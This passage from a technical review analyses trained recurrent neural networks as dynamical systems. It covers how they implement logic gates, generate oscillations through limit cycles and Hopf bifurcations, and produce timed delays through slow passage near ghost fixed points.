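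The AND networks also still worked when Jarne and Laje reduced the pulses to 55% of their training height or raised them to 600%. A unit that compares the summed input with a threshold couldn't work at both heights, because two pulses at 55% add up to 1.1 and must switch the output on, while a single pulse at 600% has a strength of 6 and must leave it off. The trained networks probably respond to the direction in which the pulses push the state, as well as how far they push it.

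Two bistable units that start at zero show how this could work. Let a pulse on input 1 push them by $(3, -1)$ and a pulse on input 2 by $(-1, 3)$, so that both pulses together push by $(2, 2)$. The activities then settle at $(0.96, -0.96)$ for input 1 alone, $(-0.96, 0.96)$ for input 2 alone and $(0.96, 0.96)$ for both. A readout that divides their sum by 1.92 gives 0, 0 and 1. Only the signs of the pushes matter, so the gate works at any pulse height. As in network 14, each input alone leads to its own low-output fixed point, but this resemblance doesn't prove that network 14 uses the same mechanism. The two-unit gate is also vulnerable to noise. Its starting point repels in both directions, so noise alone will eventually push it into one of the four corners, $(\pm 0.96, \pm 0.96)$.

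### How the readout cancels ongoing activity

After a single pulse, the units of networks 14 and 04 remain active while the output stays at zero. Jarne calls this kind of low output *passivated*. Jarne found three ways AND and XOR networks keep the output low after a pulse: the units oscillate and their contributions cancel, they settle at nonzero levels that cancel, or their activity fades to zero. Because zero is unstable in these networks, activity that appears to fade to zero may grow again in a longer trial.

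Cancelling a constant activity takes a single equation, $W_{out} h^* = 0$. For an oscillation, let unit $k$ have the output weight $w_k$ and follow $A_k \cos(\omega t + \varphi_k)$. The output is zero at all times if

$$\sum_k w_k A_k e^{i\varphi_k} = 0 ,$$

which amounts to two real equations. If the oscillation isn't a pure sine wave, each higher harmonic adds two more equations and a nonzero mean adds one. Suppose a network has two limit cycles, as network 04 does, with ten relevant harmonics each. Cancelling both takes 42 equations, and setting the high output takes one more. Fifty output weights are enough to satisfy all 43. In practice training adjusts the recurrent weights too, so it can also change the activity to make cancellation easier.

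Jarne, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Parametrized Dynamics*, measured the cancellation in 100-unit networks that had to report the sign of a pulse after a delay. Their measure is

$$\rho = \frac{\|W_{out} X\|}{\|W_{out}\|\,\|X\|} ,$$

where $X$ holds the activity of all units over some period. At a single moment, $\rho$ is the size of the cosine of the angle between the activity and the output weights. It is zero when the contributions cancel completely, and a random direction in 100 dimensions typically gives about 0.1. The activity aligned with the output weights only near the decision. Training encouraged this directly, because the error included a penalty on the squared output before the response was due. The squared error of an ordinary gate network has the same effect whenever the target is zero.

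### A second pulse

Jarne also sent trained AND networks a second set of pulses some time after the first, a situation that never occurred in training. Some responses were the same in all networks and others varied:

| State before | Second set of pulses | Output afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| low, after one pulse | one positive | low |
| low, after one pulse | two positive | high |
| high, after two pulses | two positive | high |
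| high, after two pulses | one positive | varies between networks |
| low, after one pulse | one negative | low |
| low, after one pulse | two negative | negative |
| high, after two pulses | one or two negative | varies between networks |

In the network that Jarne shows in detail, one positive pulse switched the high output back to low. The one-dimensional AND unit can't do this, because a positive pulse never lowers its state, but the two-unit gate can. From $(0.96, 0.96)$, a pulse on input 1 pushes the second unit by −1. If the pulse lasts more than 3.1 units of time, that unit changes sign and the output falls to 0; after a shorter pulse, the output stays high. Networks that agree on the trained cases can therefore differ on this one. With longer pulses, the two-unit gate also reproduces every consistent response in the table.

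The negative output needs no training. In a tanh network without bias terms, reversing the signs of the inputs and the starting state reverses the sign of the whole trajectory. Two negative pulses from rest must therefore produce exactly the opposite of the high output. Jarne and colleagues also found such mirrored responses in their 2025 networks, although the training did not explicitly require them.

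Jarne tested whether the negative pulses could return a network to its initial resting state, and none did, as expected if the resting state is unstable. A repeated single pulse leaves the low output unchanged. A flip-flop must also keep its output unchanged when the same line pulses twice, and Jarne found that the trained flip-flops behaved like these AND networks.

### NOT and the need for a bias

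In the NOT task, the output must stay low if a pulse arrives and switch on after a set time if none does. Without a bias term, only noise could switch on a network at rest. NOT was the only task for which Jarne and Laje had to add a bias term.

The bias of a single bistable unit can also set when it responds. If $\dot x = -x + 2\tanh(x) + b$ and $x$ starts at 0, it passes 1 after 2.7 time units for $b = 0.1$ and 7.3 for $b = 0.001$. A pulse through a negative input weight sends the unit to the negative attractor instead. The trained NOT networks settled at a fixed point when no pulse came. After a pulse, their activity oscillated while their output was zero, and the frequency and amplitude differed between networks.

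Jarne and Laje trained the networks with pulses that always arrived at the same time. The AND, OR and XOR networks also responded correctly to earlier and later pulses, but the NOT networks did not. This is probably because a resting network without a bias stays in the same state, so a late pulse has the same effect as an early one. In a NOT network, the state is already changing before any pulse arrives.

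### Sorting networks by their weight spectrum

Jarne trained more than 20 networks for each combination of task and initial weight type, and compared their activity with the eigenvalues of the weight matrix. The comparison relies on linearising the continuous-time equation at zero, where the eigenvalues with the largest real parts should dominate. Jarne points out that the linear theory predicts unlimited growth for real parts above 1, but that the tanh stops this growth in the actual network. A real eigenvalue outside the unit circle should then lead to a fixed level of activity, and a complex pair to an oscillation.

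Most of the trained networks fit this scheme:

- More than 70% of the AND and XOR networks had at least three eigenvalues outside the circle, usually one real and one complex pair. The real eigenvalue usually went with a fixed point for the high output and the pair with an oscillation for the low output. In less than 20% of cases it was the other way round.
- In about 10%, all the eigenvalues outside the circle were real, and both outputs corresponded to fixed levels of activity.
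- Some networks had one positive and one negative real eigenvalue outside the circle. They had a fixed level and a very fast oscillation.
- In less than 10% of the networks, more than two complex pairs lay outside. The oscillations were more complicated, but the eigenvalue farthest from the circle seemed to dominate.
- The OR networks needed only one eigenvalue with a real part above 1. Those with random normal starts mostly had just that one, while those with orthogonal starts mostly had a complex pair as well, which the inputs generally did not excite.

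Jarne attributes the difference between tasks to the number of states they require. AND and XOR need a resting state, a high state and a passivated low state, whereas OR doesn't need the passivated one. On this account, a network needs at least one real eigenvalue or one complex pair outside the unit circle for each state the pulses must produce.

### What the weight spectrum can't show

The weight spectrum describes how activity leaves zero, but a gate holds its answers at other states, where the slopes of the tanh change the Jacobian. In the single unit $h(t+1) = \tanh(1.2\,h(t))$, for example, the multiplier (the eigenvalue of the map's Jacobian) falls from 1.2 at zero to about 0.68 at the stable state near 0.66. *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks* (2017) shows that the stability matrix is a rescaled weight matrix when all units are in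 the same state. In general, each unit has its own slope, so the eigenvalues can change in ways that the weight spectrum doesn't reveal.

Network 14 shows that the number of eigenvalues outside the unit circle need not equal the number of attractors. Only one of its eigenvalues lies outside, but Jarne and Laje describe three different nonzero fixed points. The network has no bias, so each has a mirror image, which makes six. If all six are stable, the Poincaré–Hopf theorem implies at least four more fixed points besides zero, none of which can be identified from the weight spectrum. Some of the six could instead be slow points that were still drifting when the 200 ms trial ended. A search with the speed function would show which are true fixed points.

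A network with several real eigenvalues outside the circle may not have several stable states. *Dynamics of random recurrent networks with correlated low-rank structure* (2019) analyses large networks whose weights combine a random part with a few designed directions. A real eigenvalue that is well separated from the rest can have its own fixed points, but they are always unstable if another such eigenvalue is larger. Roughly, saturation at a fixed point lowers the average slope until it cancels the growth from that point's own eigenvalue. With eigenvalues of 1.5 and 2, the average slope at the fixed points of the smaller eigenvalue is 1/1.5, so activity along the larger eigenvalue's direction still grows by a factor of 2/1.5, or about 1.33. Complex eigenvalues have no corresponding fixed points in this theory.

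A gate can also work with no eigenvalue outside the circle. The recurrent weights

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} -0.9 & 7.2 \\ -0.225 & 1.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

have the eigenvalues 0.9 and 0, so zero is stable. But the map $h(t+1) = \tanh(Wh(t))$ has another stable fixed point at about $(1.00, 0.87)$, with multipliers of 0.43 and 0. If each pulse reaches the second unit for one step through a weight of 0.06, a single pulse dies away and two simultaneous pulses carry the state to this fixed point. With a readout of the second unit, the network computes AND and, unlike the trained networks, starts from a stable resting state.

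This works because $W$ is far from *normal* (a normal matrix has eigenvectors at right angles). A normal matrix with all its eigenvalues inside the circle shrinks every state, and the tanh shrinks it further, so all activity dies away. A normal matrix therefore needs at least one eigenvalue outside the circle to sustain activity. Jarne found that networks trained from orthogonal initial weights remained approximately normal, which probably helps explain why the requirement held for them.

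Jarne also tested whether the networks can temporarily amplify some disturbances. Every network met the condition for this, which is that the largest eigenvalue of $\tfrac12(W + W^{T})$ exceeds 1. But this eigenvalue is never smaller than the largest real part of any eigenvalue of the weight matrix $W$, so a network with a real eigenvalue above 1 meets the condition automatically.

The classification is still a useful summary of Jarne's trained networks. The standard deviation of their weights changed by less than 0.5% during training, which suggests that the eigenvalues outside the circle stayed close to it. In a single unit with a weight of 1.05, the stable activity is only 0.37 and the activation function's slope there is still 0.86, so the weight matrix approximates the Jacobian fairly well. The approximation is worse for larger eigenvalues.

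For networks with complex leading eigenvalues, Jarne gives the approximate frequency of the oscillation as

$$f = \frac{1}{2\pi}\,\frac{\mathrm{Im}\,\lambda}{\mathrm{Re}\,\lambda} .$$

This is a continuous-time result. Suppose saturation lowers the slope of every unit to the same average value $g$. A steady oscillation in the flow requires $g\,\mathrm{Re}\,\lambda = 1$, and its angular frequency is $g\,\mathrm{Im}\,\lambda$, which gives the formula. But the simulated networks are maps. There, a steady oscillation requires $g|\lambda| = 1$, and the state turns by the angle of $\lambda$ at each step, whatever the value of $g$. With steps of one millisecond, the two calculations compare as follows:

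| $\lambda$ | Published formula | Angle per step |
|---|---|---|
| $1.002 + 0.191i$ | 30.3 Hz | 30.0 Hz |
| $0.75 + 0.75i$ | 159 Hz | 125 Hz |
| $0.2 + 1.04i$ | 828 Hz | 220 Hz |
| $-0.5 + 0.94i$ | −299 Hz | 328 Hz |

The formula and the angle agree for slow oscillations. For fast ones, the formula can give frequencies above 500 Hz, which are impossible for a map with one-millisecond steps. The angle is exact for activity near zero. In a full-sized oscillation, the slopes differ between units and change during the cycle, so the frequency has to be measured from the activity itself.

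## Generating oscillations: limit cycles and the fixed points inside them

Some of the trained gate networks keep oscillating while their output stays at zero. When the task is to produce a rhythm, the output itself has to keep oscillating at the right frequency and amplitude without a rhythmic input. A linear network can't do this reliably, because its oscillations grow or die away unless a pair of eigenvalues lies exactly on the stability boundary. Even then, the amplitude depends on the initial state. A limit cycle has a fixed amplitude, and the state returns to the cycle after a disturbance.

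### How a rhythm grows and stops growing

Near a fixed point with a complex eigenvalue pair, a small disturbance spirals. If the pair is on the unstable side of the boundary, the spiral widens until the units begin to saturate. Saturation weakens the feedback, and growth stops where the two effects balance. The simplest equation with this behaviour uses a complex number $z$ for the position in the plane of the spiral:

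$$\dot z = (\mu + i\omega)\,z - |z|^2 z .$$

Writing $z = re^{i\theta}$ separates the size of the oscillation from its angle:

$$\dot r = \mu r - r^3, \qquad \dot\theta = \omega .$$

If $\mu$ is negative, every state spirals into the fixed point at zero. If $\mu$ is positive, $r$ grows when it is below $\sqrt\mu$ and shrinks when it is above, so every state except zero ends up on a circle of radius $\sqrt\mu$, moving around it at angular frequency $\omega$. As $\mu$ rises through zero, the circle emerges from the fixed point and widens, which is called a *Hopf bifurcation*. In a map, the equivalent is a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation, where the modulus of a pair of complex eigenvalues passes 1.

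With steps of one millisecond, a 30 Hz oscillation turns by 0.1885 radians per step. One cycle takes 33.3 steps, which is not a whole number, so the states of an exact 30 Hz oscillation first repeat after 100 steps, or three cycles. Two tanh units with the recurrent weights

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1.002 & -0.191 \\ 0.191 & 1.002 \end{pmatrix}$$

come very close to this frequency. Their eigenvalues are the pair $1.002 \pm 0.191i$ from the earlier example, with a modulus of 1.02. Averaging the cubic term of the tanh over a cycle gives a final radius of about 0.28. A disturbance of 0.01 takes about 140 steps to reach half that size. If the modulus is 1.08 instead, four times as far above 1, the radius roughly doubles to 0.53, as the square-root rule predicts.

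### One network, 51 sine waves

Sussillo and Barak trained all the weights and biases of their 200-unit sine-wave network with Hessian-free optimisation, which uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope. Before each training batch, they drove the network with a sine wave at the target frequency to bring it to a suitable state. After training, the constant input alone produced the oscillation.

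For each of the 51 input values, Sussillo and Barak searched from states on the corresponding orbit and found a fixed point in the middle of it. Each point had 198 stable directions and two unstable ones, whose eigenvalues formed a complex pair. The imaginary part of the pair closely matched the target frequency at every input. For the four slowest oscillations, the search also found a second fixed point outside the orbit, but they based their analysis on the central one.

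The network produces every frequency with the same weights and the same mechanism. Changing the input moves the fixed point to a place where the tanh slopes are different, which changes the Jacobian and therefore the speed of rotation.

In a two-dimensional flow, every closed orbit surrounds at least one fixed point. *Recurrent neural chemical reaction networks trained to switch dynamical behaviours* (2026) gives an example from simulated chemistry, where training on points around a circle produced a stable limit cycle close to the circle, with an unstable fixed point inside it. In 200 dimensions, an orbit can go around a region that contains no fixed point, so the central points in the sine-wave network are a finding about how that network works rather than a geometric necessity.

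### Why a point the network never visits predicts the frequency

In the equation for $z$, the cubic term acts only along the radius. On the circle, it cancels the growth $\mu r$ but doesn't change the rotation, so the fixed point's eigenvalues give the exact frequency even though the state is far from the fixed point. With $\mu = 0.02$ and $\omega = 0.1885$, the linear part of the motion on the circle is more than nine times as large as the cubic part.

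In a network, saturation usually affects the rotation too. By Jarne's formula, a weight eigenvalue $a + ib$ gives a full-sized oscillation in continuous time an angular frequency of approximately $b/a$. If all units have the slope $g_0$ at the fixed point, the growth rate there is $\mu = g_0a - 1$ and the predicted frequency is $g_0b$. The ratio of the predicted frequency to the actual one is then

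$$\frac{g_0 b}{b/a} = g_0 a = 1 + \mu .$$

A growth rate of 0.05 per time constant makes the prediction about 5% too high. The close match in the sine-wave network suggests that its growth rates were small, which is consistent with Sussillo and Barak's description of the oscillatory dynamics around the fixed points as slightly unstable.

They also tested the linear approximation by expanding the equation of motion around each fixed point. Along all 51 trajectories, the linear term was at least twice as large as the quadratic one. This supports their explanation but isn't sufficient alone. In a tanh network without biases or input, the quadratic term at zero vanishes by symmetry, so the linear term would exceed it at any amplitude. The test also leaves out the cubic term, which limits the oscillation in that case.

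The prediction should fail when growth is fast compared with rotation. The standard example is the van der Pol oscillator, $\ddot x - \mu(1 - x^2)\dot x + x = 0$, originally a model of an electronic circuit. Its only fixed point is at zero:

| $\mu$ | Cycle length predicted at the fixed point | Actual cycle length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.31 | 6.30 |
| 1 | 7.26 | 6.66 |
| 5 | none (both eigenvalues are real) | 11.6 |

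At $\mu = 5$, the state moves slowly along one part of its orbit and then jumps to another. The fixed point is still inside the orbit and unstable, but its eigenvalues are real, so they don't give an oscillation frequency. A network trained to output sharp pulses at regular intervals could work like this, whereas the weakly unstable case is better suited to producing a smooth sine wave.

### Starting an oscillation with a pulse

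Jarne and Laje's triggered task lacks the constant input that sustained each sine wave, so the network must produce the 30 Hz oscillation by itself after the pulse. This was the only task they studied that all the successful networks solved in the same way, with a limit cycle. Their evidence is the principal components of the activity and the eigenvalues of the recurrent weights.

The network must also stay quiet if no pulse arrives, even though its input is noisy. The two-unit oscillator above would fail here, because noise would start it within a 200-step trial. A trained network could avoid this if its resting state were only very weakly unstable, or if noise led it to another state with zero output. A third possibility is that the resting state is stable and a limit cycle exists alongside it. A small change to the first equation gives this arrangement:

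$$\dot z = (\mu + i\omega)\,z + |z|^2 z - |z|^4 z .$$

With $\mu = -0.1$, zero is a stable fixed point, surrounded by an unstable cycle of radius 0.34 and a stable one of radius 0.94. A pulse that leaves the state inside the unstable cycle produces a ripple that dies away, and a stronger pulse starts a lasting oscillation. The fixed point has no unstable directions, so judged by that point's eigenvalues alone, the network would seem unable to sustain a rhythm. Applying gradually stronger pulses to a trained network at rest would show which arrangement it uses.

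Jarne and Laje call the task a finite-duration oscillator and say that the oscillation should last for a certain time, but their analysis does not explain what ends it. A true limit cycle goes on forever unless something disturbs it. The simplest reading is that the oscillation ends only because the trial does. Their trials last 200 to 500 ms, which leaves room for at most 15 cycles, so other mechanisms could look the same. A long noise-free run would help to tell them apart:

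| Mechanism | What a long run would show |
|---|---|
| Stable limit cycle | The oscillation continues at the same size |
| Slowly decaying spiral | Once small, it shrinks by the same factor in every cycle |
| Unstable limit cycle | It looks steady for some time, then stops |
| Slow change that carries the network through a bifurcation | Its size or frequency drifts before it stops |

*Dynamical mean-field theory of latching Potts networks* (2026) analyses an unstable cycle in a model whose activity alternates between stored memories. Small deviations grow with each cycle until the activity leaves the cycle and dies out, so the number of alternations can be estimated from the growth factor per cycle. If a deviation starts at 0.001, grows by a factor of 1.5 per cycle and ends the rhythm when it reaches 0.3, the rhythm lasts about 14 cycles, or just under half a second at 30 Hz. A starting deviation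 ten times smaller adds almost six cycles, so noise would make the duration unreliable.

### An oscillation that appears during training

DelMastro, Arora and colleagues (2023), in *On the Dynamics of Learning Time-Aware Behavior with RNNs*, followed networks through training and watched the oscillation appear. Their task is a flip-flop that depends on a hidden clock. Time runs in "days" of ten steps, five of daylight and five of night. At every step the network receives a symbol, a or b, at random. Symbol b always sets the output to state 2, while symbol a sets it to state 1 by day and state 2 by night. The input doesn't indicate the time, so the network has to track it internally.

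The networks had 32 tanh units and trained on sequences of 60 steps. They learned symbol b first. On average, their accuracy on symbol a stayed close to chance (50%) for at least half of training, then rose quickly from below 65% to above 90%, and then slowly passed 99%.

At each training step, DelMastro and colleagues held the input symbol (a or b) constant, found the corresponding fixed point and computed the largest eigenvalue modulus of its Jacobian. At first both fixed points were stable. The leading eigenvalues then became complex, and disturbances took longer and longer to spiral inwards. Eventually the modulus passed 1 and a sustained oscillation appeared. Across 15 runs, the modulus averaged close to 1 when accuracy on symbol a passed 75%. The fixed point for symbol b usually became unstable slightly later, after accuracy had begun to rise.

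An unstable fixed point doesn't guarantee a cycle, because the state could move to another attractor. DelMastro and colleagues therefore ran the networks and confirmed that the orbits exist. The trained networks' hidden states formed two rings, one for each possible last symbol, and position along a ring encoded the time of day. The orbits were quasi-periodic, meaning that after ten steps the state returned close to where it had been, but not exactly there.

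Accuracy rises when the bifurcation occurs, which is strong evidence that the networks use the cycle as a clock. But a network can keep time for a while without a cycle. At a modulus of 0.99, a decaying oscillation keeps 55% of its size after 60 steps, but only 16% after 180. When DelMastro and colleagues trained on sequences of 180 steps, accuracy passed 75% at a higher modulus. They attribute this to longer sequences needing a more precise period. If the period were 10.05 steps, the clock would be wrong by 0.3 steps after 60 steps and by 0.9 after 180, enough to cause mistakes around dawn and dusk. Longer sequences also need slower decay, which may contribute.

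### Switching between rhythms

*Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* trains 20 networks, each of which has to produce four rhythms and switch between them: theta (4 to 7 Hz), alpha (up to 13 Hz), beta (up to 29 Hz) and gamma (30 to 50 Hz). A 100 ms pulse on one of four input lines selects the band, and the rhythm must then continue for more than four seconds without input. The output is the unweighted average of 100 leaky tanh units, and the error depends only on the share of output power in the chosen band. Training also adjusts each unit's time constant, which starts at 50 ms. All 20 networks learned the task.

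Each input value in the sine-wave generator defines a separate system. Here the input is zero between pulses, so all four rhythms must coexist in the same system, and a pulse moves the state from one to another. The study examined this for beta and gamma in one network, chosen because largely the same units carried both rhythms. Searches near the average activity of each rhythm found two different fixed points, each with a single unstable complex pair:

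| Rhythm | Modulus of the pair | Predicted frequency | Main frequency in a free run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta | 1.008 | 27.7 Hz | 26.6 Hz |
| Gamma | 1.011 | 34.4 Hz | 32.0 Hz |

Both predictions are slightly too high, as expected from saturation in a leaky network. If all units had the same time constant and saturated equally, time constants between 5 ms and 13.5 ms (the median learned value) would give a beta oscillation between 26.9 and 25.5 Hz and a gamma oscillation between 33.1 and 31.1 Hz. Each measured frequency falls within its range. Saturation could therefore explain the whole discrepancy, although the calculation is rough because the trained time constants vary widely.

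The average tanh slope was 0.79 in the beta state and 0.86 in the gamma state. When the researchers held the weights fixed and gradually changed the slopes from one set to the other, the frequency of the unstable pair moved continuously from beta to gamma. A pulse can therefore change the rhythm by shifting the network's average activity, much as the constant input does in the sine-wave generator.

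In other cases, different units carry different rhythms. Across all 20 networks, units with shorter time constants had larger gamma oscillations (a rank correlation of −0.82), while theta hardly depended on the time constant (−0.15). The researchers froze selected units at their average activity, which removes their oscillation but keeps their contribution to the average. Freezing the fastest 10% of units reduced the median beta and gamma power to zero. Freezing the slowest 10% left 79% of beta power and 96% of gamma power. The freezing began at the start of each rhythm, so the fast units may be needed to start beta and gamma, to maintain them or both.

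When the output switched from alpha to beta, the units' alpha oscillations shrank in 7 networks. In the other 13, the units kept oscillating in the alpha band, but their contributions cancelled in the average. In one of these networks, the units' alpha oscillations were on average almost twice as large during beta as during alpha, yet alpha had almost disappeared from the output. This could happen if two groups of units followed the same 10 Hz wave half a cycle apart. Their 10 Hz components would cancel, but any 20 Hz components would add up, because half a cycle at 10 Hz is a full cycle at 20 Hz. The output can therefore oscillate at a different frequency from the hidden units.

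### Finding cycles and testing their stability

A search for fixed points can't find a limit cycle, because the state never stops moving on it. With $\mu = 0.02$ and $\omega = 0.1885$, the speed function $q$ is about $3.6 \times 10^{-4}$ everywhere on the cycle. If the threshold for slow points is too loose, the search may accept states on a small, slow cycle as slow points. Running the network finds stable cycles but misses unstable ones, including those that form the boundary between two basins.

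A *Poincaré return map* turns the search for a cycle in a flow into a search for a fixed point. Researchers choose a surface that the orbit crosses, start the network at a point on the surface and record where the trajectory next crosses it in the same direction. A point that returns to itself lies on a closed orbit. For the first equation in $z$, a half-line from the centre can serve as the surface, and the map from one crossing to the next is

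$$P(r) = \frac{\sqrt\mu}{\sqrt{1 + (\mu/r^2 - 1)\,e^{-2\mu T}}}, \qquad T = \frac{2\pi}{\omega} .$$

With the same values, a trajectory that starts at a radius of 0.050 returns at 0.084, 0.116, 0.133 and 0.139 as it approaches the cycle at 0.141. The slope of $P$ at the cycle is $e^{-2\mu T} = 0.26$, so each turn reduces a small deviation from the cycle to about a quarter of its size.

In a network of $N$ units, the surface has $N - 1$ dimensions and the slope becomes a matrix. Its eigenvalues are the *Floquet multipliers*, the factors by which small deviations grow or shrink over one cycle. Following the linearised equation around the orbit for one period gives the same multipliers plus one more, which always equals 1 because a push along the orbit only makes the state arrive earlier or later. The cycle is stable if all the other multipliers lie inside the unit circle. *Synchronous Propagation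 of Periodic Signals in Feedforward Networks of Standard Model Neurons* (2025) notes that exact formulas for the multipliers are rare, so researchers usually compute them numerically.

For a discrete network whose orbit repeats exactly after $k$ steps, the multipliers are the eigenvalues of the product of the $k$ Jacobians along the orbit. Quasi-periodic orbits, like those of the periodic flip-flop, never repeat exactly, so this calculation does not apply to them. Researchers can instead measure the average growth rates of small deviations over a long run. On a stable quasi-periodic loop, one rate is zero and the others are negative.

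A good fit to the training data doesn't make a cycle stable. *Long-Time Trajectory Approximation via SA-NODEs* (2026) points out that the return map of a learned flow may not shrink deviations at all, so researchers must check stability in the trained model or build it into the training. Saturation can make the problem worse in neural ODEs, which use a neural network to compute the rate of change directly. *Activation Saturation and Floquet Spectrum Collapse in Neural ODEs* (2026) proves that when layers are strongly saturated along an orbit, the product of the multipliers must stay close to 1, so the orbit can't attract strongly in all directions. This restriction doesn't apply to leaky networks, because the term $-h$ shrinks deviations even when the tanh is flat. Without self-connections, the product of the multipliers is $e^{-NT}$, with $T$ measured in time constants. This is extremely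 small for 50 units, but a single multiplier outside the unit circle still makes the cycle unstable.

A network can also oscillate because its input does. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) studies networks that control an agent and receive periodic input. If a network's update always brings states closer together, the network has a unique attracting cycle. The study analyses this cycle by recording the state once per input period. Such a cycle needs no unstable fixed point. The oscillation dies away when the input becomes constant, whereas a self-sustained one can continue.

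Brändle and colleagues can calculate exactly where a cycle lies in a piecewise-linear flow. The cycle passes through a sequence of $r$ regions, and within each region the trajectory is a sum of exponentials. The unknowns are the $M - 1$ free coordinates of a starting point on a region boundary and the time spent in each region. They must satisfy $M - 1 + r$ equations, which require the trajectory to cross each boundary at the right time and return to its starting point. For 25 units and four regions, there are 28 equations with 28 unknowns. The equations hold for stable, unstable and saddle cycles. In networks with fewer than 40 units, fewer than 30 of them ReLUs, a search took less than 15 seconds on eight processor cores.

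The same calculation gives the multipliers. Because the velocity is continuous across the region boundaries, deviations don't jump there, so the full matrix for the cycle is the product of the matrix exponentials, one per region.

Brändle and colleagues applied the method to a network trained on voltage recordings from a cortical neuron. They found a stable fixed point alongside a limit cycle that corresponds to regular spiking. A network with this structure can stay silent until a strong enough pulse starts the rhythm. The solver needs an initial guess for the sequence of regions and the time spent in each, and it can miss cycles if the guess is poor, though it tolerated large errors in the times and the starting point when tested on a cycle with 22 regions. It also relies on exact solutions within each region, which tanh networks don't have, so researchers have to compute the return map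 for those networks by simulation.

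## Producing delays and intervals

A limit cycle keeps time by repeating, but other timing tasks require a single event. After a cue, the output must stay low for a set time and then switch on. Attractors like those of a flip-flop can store the cue but can't time the response, because a state that has reached a fixed point no longer changes.

The single unit with a recurrent weight of 2 loses information about elapsed time within a few steps. Near the attractor at 0.96, each step shrinks a displacement to 17% of its size, so a displacement of 0.1 falls to 0.0005 in three steps. If the activity has noise of 0.001, no readout can reliably distinguish the third step from the thirtieth.

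In *Low dimensional dynamics for working memory and time encoding*, Cueva, Saez and colleagues tested whether neural activity carries information about time by training a classifier to decide which of two moments a pattern of activity came from. At a fixed point activity stops changing, so the classifier's accuracy is close to chance, or 50%. They also trained a recurrent network on a task from monkey experiments, comparing the frequencies of two vibrations separated by 3 or 6 seconds. The network stored the first frequency at fixed points, so its activity did not indicate how much time had passed. Its activity kept changing during the delay only when they added an output that had to anticipate the second vibration.

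A short delay can make slowly changing activity look like a fixed point. Using recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys doing this task, Cueva and colleagues could distinguish moments more than a second apart, but not moments within the same half second. In a task with a delay of only 1.5 seconds, activity recorded from other brain areas looked constant after an initial transient. It may have been changing just as slowly, with too little time for the change to become detectable.

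Networks that have to wait use three kinds of motion:

- The state drifts along a path of slow points, and the output switches when it leaves the path.
- The state moves part of the way around a limit cycle, and the output switches when it crosses into another part of the cycle.
- The state passes through a long series of different states, and the readout responds to the one that comes at the right time.

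### The arithmetic of slow passage

The simplest equation for slow passage has one variable:

$$\dot x = x^2 + r .$$

As in the earlier saddle-node example, there are two fixed points when $r$ is negative and only a ghost when $r$ is slightly positive. The state then passes zero at a speed of just $r$. Since $dt = dx/(x^2 + r)$, the time to pass from far on the negative side to far on the positive side is

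$$T = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \frac{dx}{x^2 + r} = \frac{1}{\sqrt r}\left[\arctan\frac{x}{\sqrt r}\right]_{-\infty}^{\infty} = \frac{\pi}{\sqrt r} .$$

For $r = 0.01$ this gives a delay of 31.4 time units. The infinite limits make little difference, because the state covers the distant parts very quickly. Passing from −1 to 1 takes 29.4 of the 31.4 units, and passing from −0.1 to 0.1 takes half of the total. A delay of 100 needs $r = (\pi/100)^2$, or about 0.00099. If the state starts at zero, it makes only half the passage, so the delay is $\pi/(2\sqrt r)$.

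The same formula applies to a network whose speed along a slow path is approximately $a + bx^2$, with $r$ replaced by $ab$. For example, when the input to the bistable tanh unit is just above its threshold of 0.533, $a$ is the input minus the threshold and $b$ is 0.707. The passage takes about 44 units of time with an input of 0.54 and about 80 with an input of 0.535.

Differentiating $T$ shows how sensitive the delay is:

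$$\frac{dT}{dr} = -\frac{\pi}{2r^{3/2}} = -\frac{T^3}{2\pi^2} .$$

The effect of a fixed error in $r$ grows with the cube of the delay. An error of 0.0001 has these effects:

| Intended delay | Required $r$ | Delay if $r$ is 0.0001 too high | Delay if $r$ is 0.0001 too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31.4 | 0.01 | 31.3 | 31.6 |
| 100 | 0.00099 | 95 | 105 |
| 300 | 0.00011 | 217 | 1,011 |
| 1,000 | 0.00001 | 300 | never switches |

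A 10% error in $r$ changes the delay by only about 5%. Long delays are still hard to train because they require a tiny $r$, and training changes the weights in finite steps. A step that hardly affects a short delay can make a long one infinite.

### Why long delays are hard to learn

Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost mechanism*, the source of the cue-matching task in the section on logic gates, worked out what this sensitivity does to training. Their simplest model is the equation above with $r$ as its only trainable parameter. The state starts at zero, and the output should be 0 until time $T$ and 1 from $T$ to $2T$. The output switches when $x$ escapes, so the error is the length of time for which it is wrong:

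$$L(r) = \left|\,T - \frac{\pi}{2\sqrt r}\,\right| \quad \text{if the switch comes before } 2T, \qquad L(r) = T \quad \text{otherwise.}$$

The error is zero at $r^* = \pi^2/(4T^2)$. When $r$ is below $r^*/4$, the switch would come after the trial has ended, so the output stays at 0 throughout. A small change in $r$ then doesn't affect the error, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent cannot change $r$. Dinc and colleagues call this region the no-learning zone.

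Training can fall into it even from the correct solution. The error has a sharp corner at $r^*$, where the gradient jumps between $-2T^3/\pi^2$ and $+2T^3/\pi^2$ instead of fading to zero. A learning rate $\alpha$ turns this into a step in $r$ of $2\alpha T^3/\pi^2$, and the edge of the no-learning zone is only $3r^*/4$ away. Setting the two equal gives the largest usable learning rate:

$$\alpha^* = \frac{3\pi^4}{32}\,T^{-5} \approx 9.1\,T^{-5} .$$

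For a delay of 100, the largest usable learning rate is about $9 \times 10^{-10}$, and simulations of the model confirmed that learning failed above this value. Averaging the error over time, as most training programs do, changes the rate's scaling with the delay $T$ to $T^{-4}$, so doubling the delay reduces the largest usable rate by a factor of 16.

A very small learning rate makes training slow at first if $r$ starts far above its correct value. At ten times that value, the gradient is about 32 times weaker than near the solution. Learning speeds up as $r$ falls, so the error plateaus and then drops abruptly. In the simulations, the drop came after about 1,500 updates at a learning rate of $10^{-10}$. Throughout training, $r$ remained positive and no fixed point appeared or vanished, so the drop did not reflect a bifurcation, although a sudden drop in error can look like a sign of one.

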